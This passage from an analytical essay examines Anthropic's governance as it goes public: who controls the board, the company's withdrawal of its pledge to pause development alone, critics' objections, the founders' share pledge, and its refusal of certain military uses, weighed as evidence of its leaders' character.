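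In practice, eleven people now choose the board: the seven founders and the four trustees. The trustees also choose their own successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are both directors. If the three directors the founders elect support him, removing him by a simple majority would take the votes of all four directors chosen by the trust.

Selectorate theory suggests that such a small group could still make demands on him. The other founders are hard to replace, like the generals in a junta, so they needn't fear losing their positions if they side with a rival. But personal ties may matter more than this calculation. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite research that found that chief executives who are close to their directors keep their jobs longer.

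Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders will receive a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's independence from the founders depends partly on the staff, and would be weaker if automation left only a few employees whom the founders had picked carefully.

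Founders' freedom from shareholder control could still benefit the public, because it would let them delay a dangerous model even if investors wanted the revenue. But it would also let them ignore investors who thought they were being reckless.

### The promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to hold back more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers didn't. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants further restraints to apply to the whole industry.

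Critics think Anthropic gave up its promise so that it could stay in the race. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision in February.

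Both explanations could be true. A pause by one company might achieve little, and that company would lose customers, investors and ambitious staff. A public-spirited leader and a self-serving one would both feel this pressure, so the decision is weaker evidence of character than critics suggest. Suppose 60 percent of public-spirited leaders in this position would drop the promise, and 90 percent of self-serving ones. Someone who began with even odds should put the chance that the leader is public-spirited at 40 percent after the promise is dropped.

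Anthropic made this promise when it was a much smaller company and a pause seemed a distant prospect. It withdrew the promise as its models became more capable and the race more intense, which is when the promise would have mattered most. The decision shows that companies can't be counted on to keep a voluntary commitment under that kind of pressure if nobody can enforce it.

### Which conduct was costly

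Much of an AI company's safety work reveals little about its leaders' character. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want models that are reliable and don't leak their data, so a founder who cared only about money would pay for much of the same research. Publishing it also helps attract researchers.

The founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares looks more expensive. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83 per share (Anthropic 2026). Each would keep about $4 billion. Keeping the promise would be good evidence that they don't care only about money. It would show much less about how they would use power, because they can give away the shares without losing control.

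Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is better evidence. Hegseth imposed the sanctions after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its leaders risked losing government contracts and other customers who worked with the military. The refusal also had commercial benefits, since many employees approved and Anthropic's app soon reached the top of Apple's download chart. But the leaders couldn't have been sure of those benefits in advance, and a purely self-serving company would probably have found a compromise. Still, the company needed its staff's goodwill, so we can't infer from the refusal what the same leaders would do without that need.

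Giving the trust a majority of the board was a different kind of sacrifice, because it let outsiders remove the founders. But it may also have reassured customers and recruits, and the founders risked little if they expected to be able to overrule the trust. A real disagreement would be more informative. If the trust's directors blocked a profitable model and the founders accepted this, although they could have won the employees' support to override it, their decision would be hard to explain as good business.
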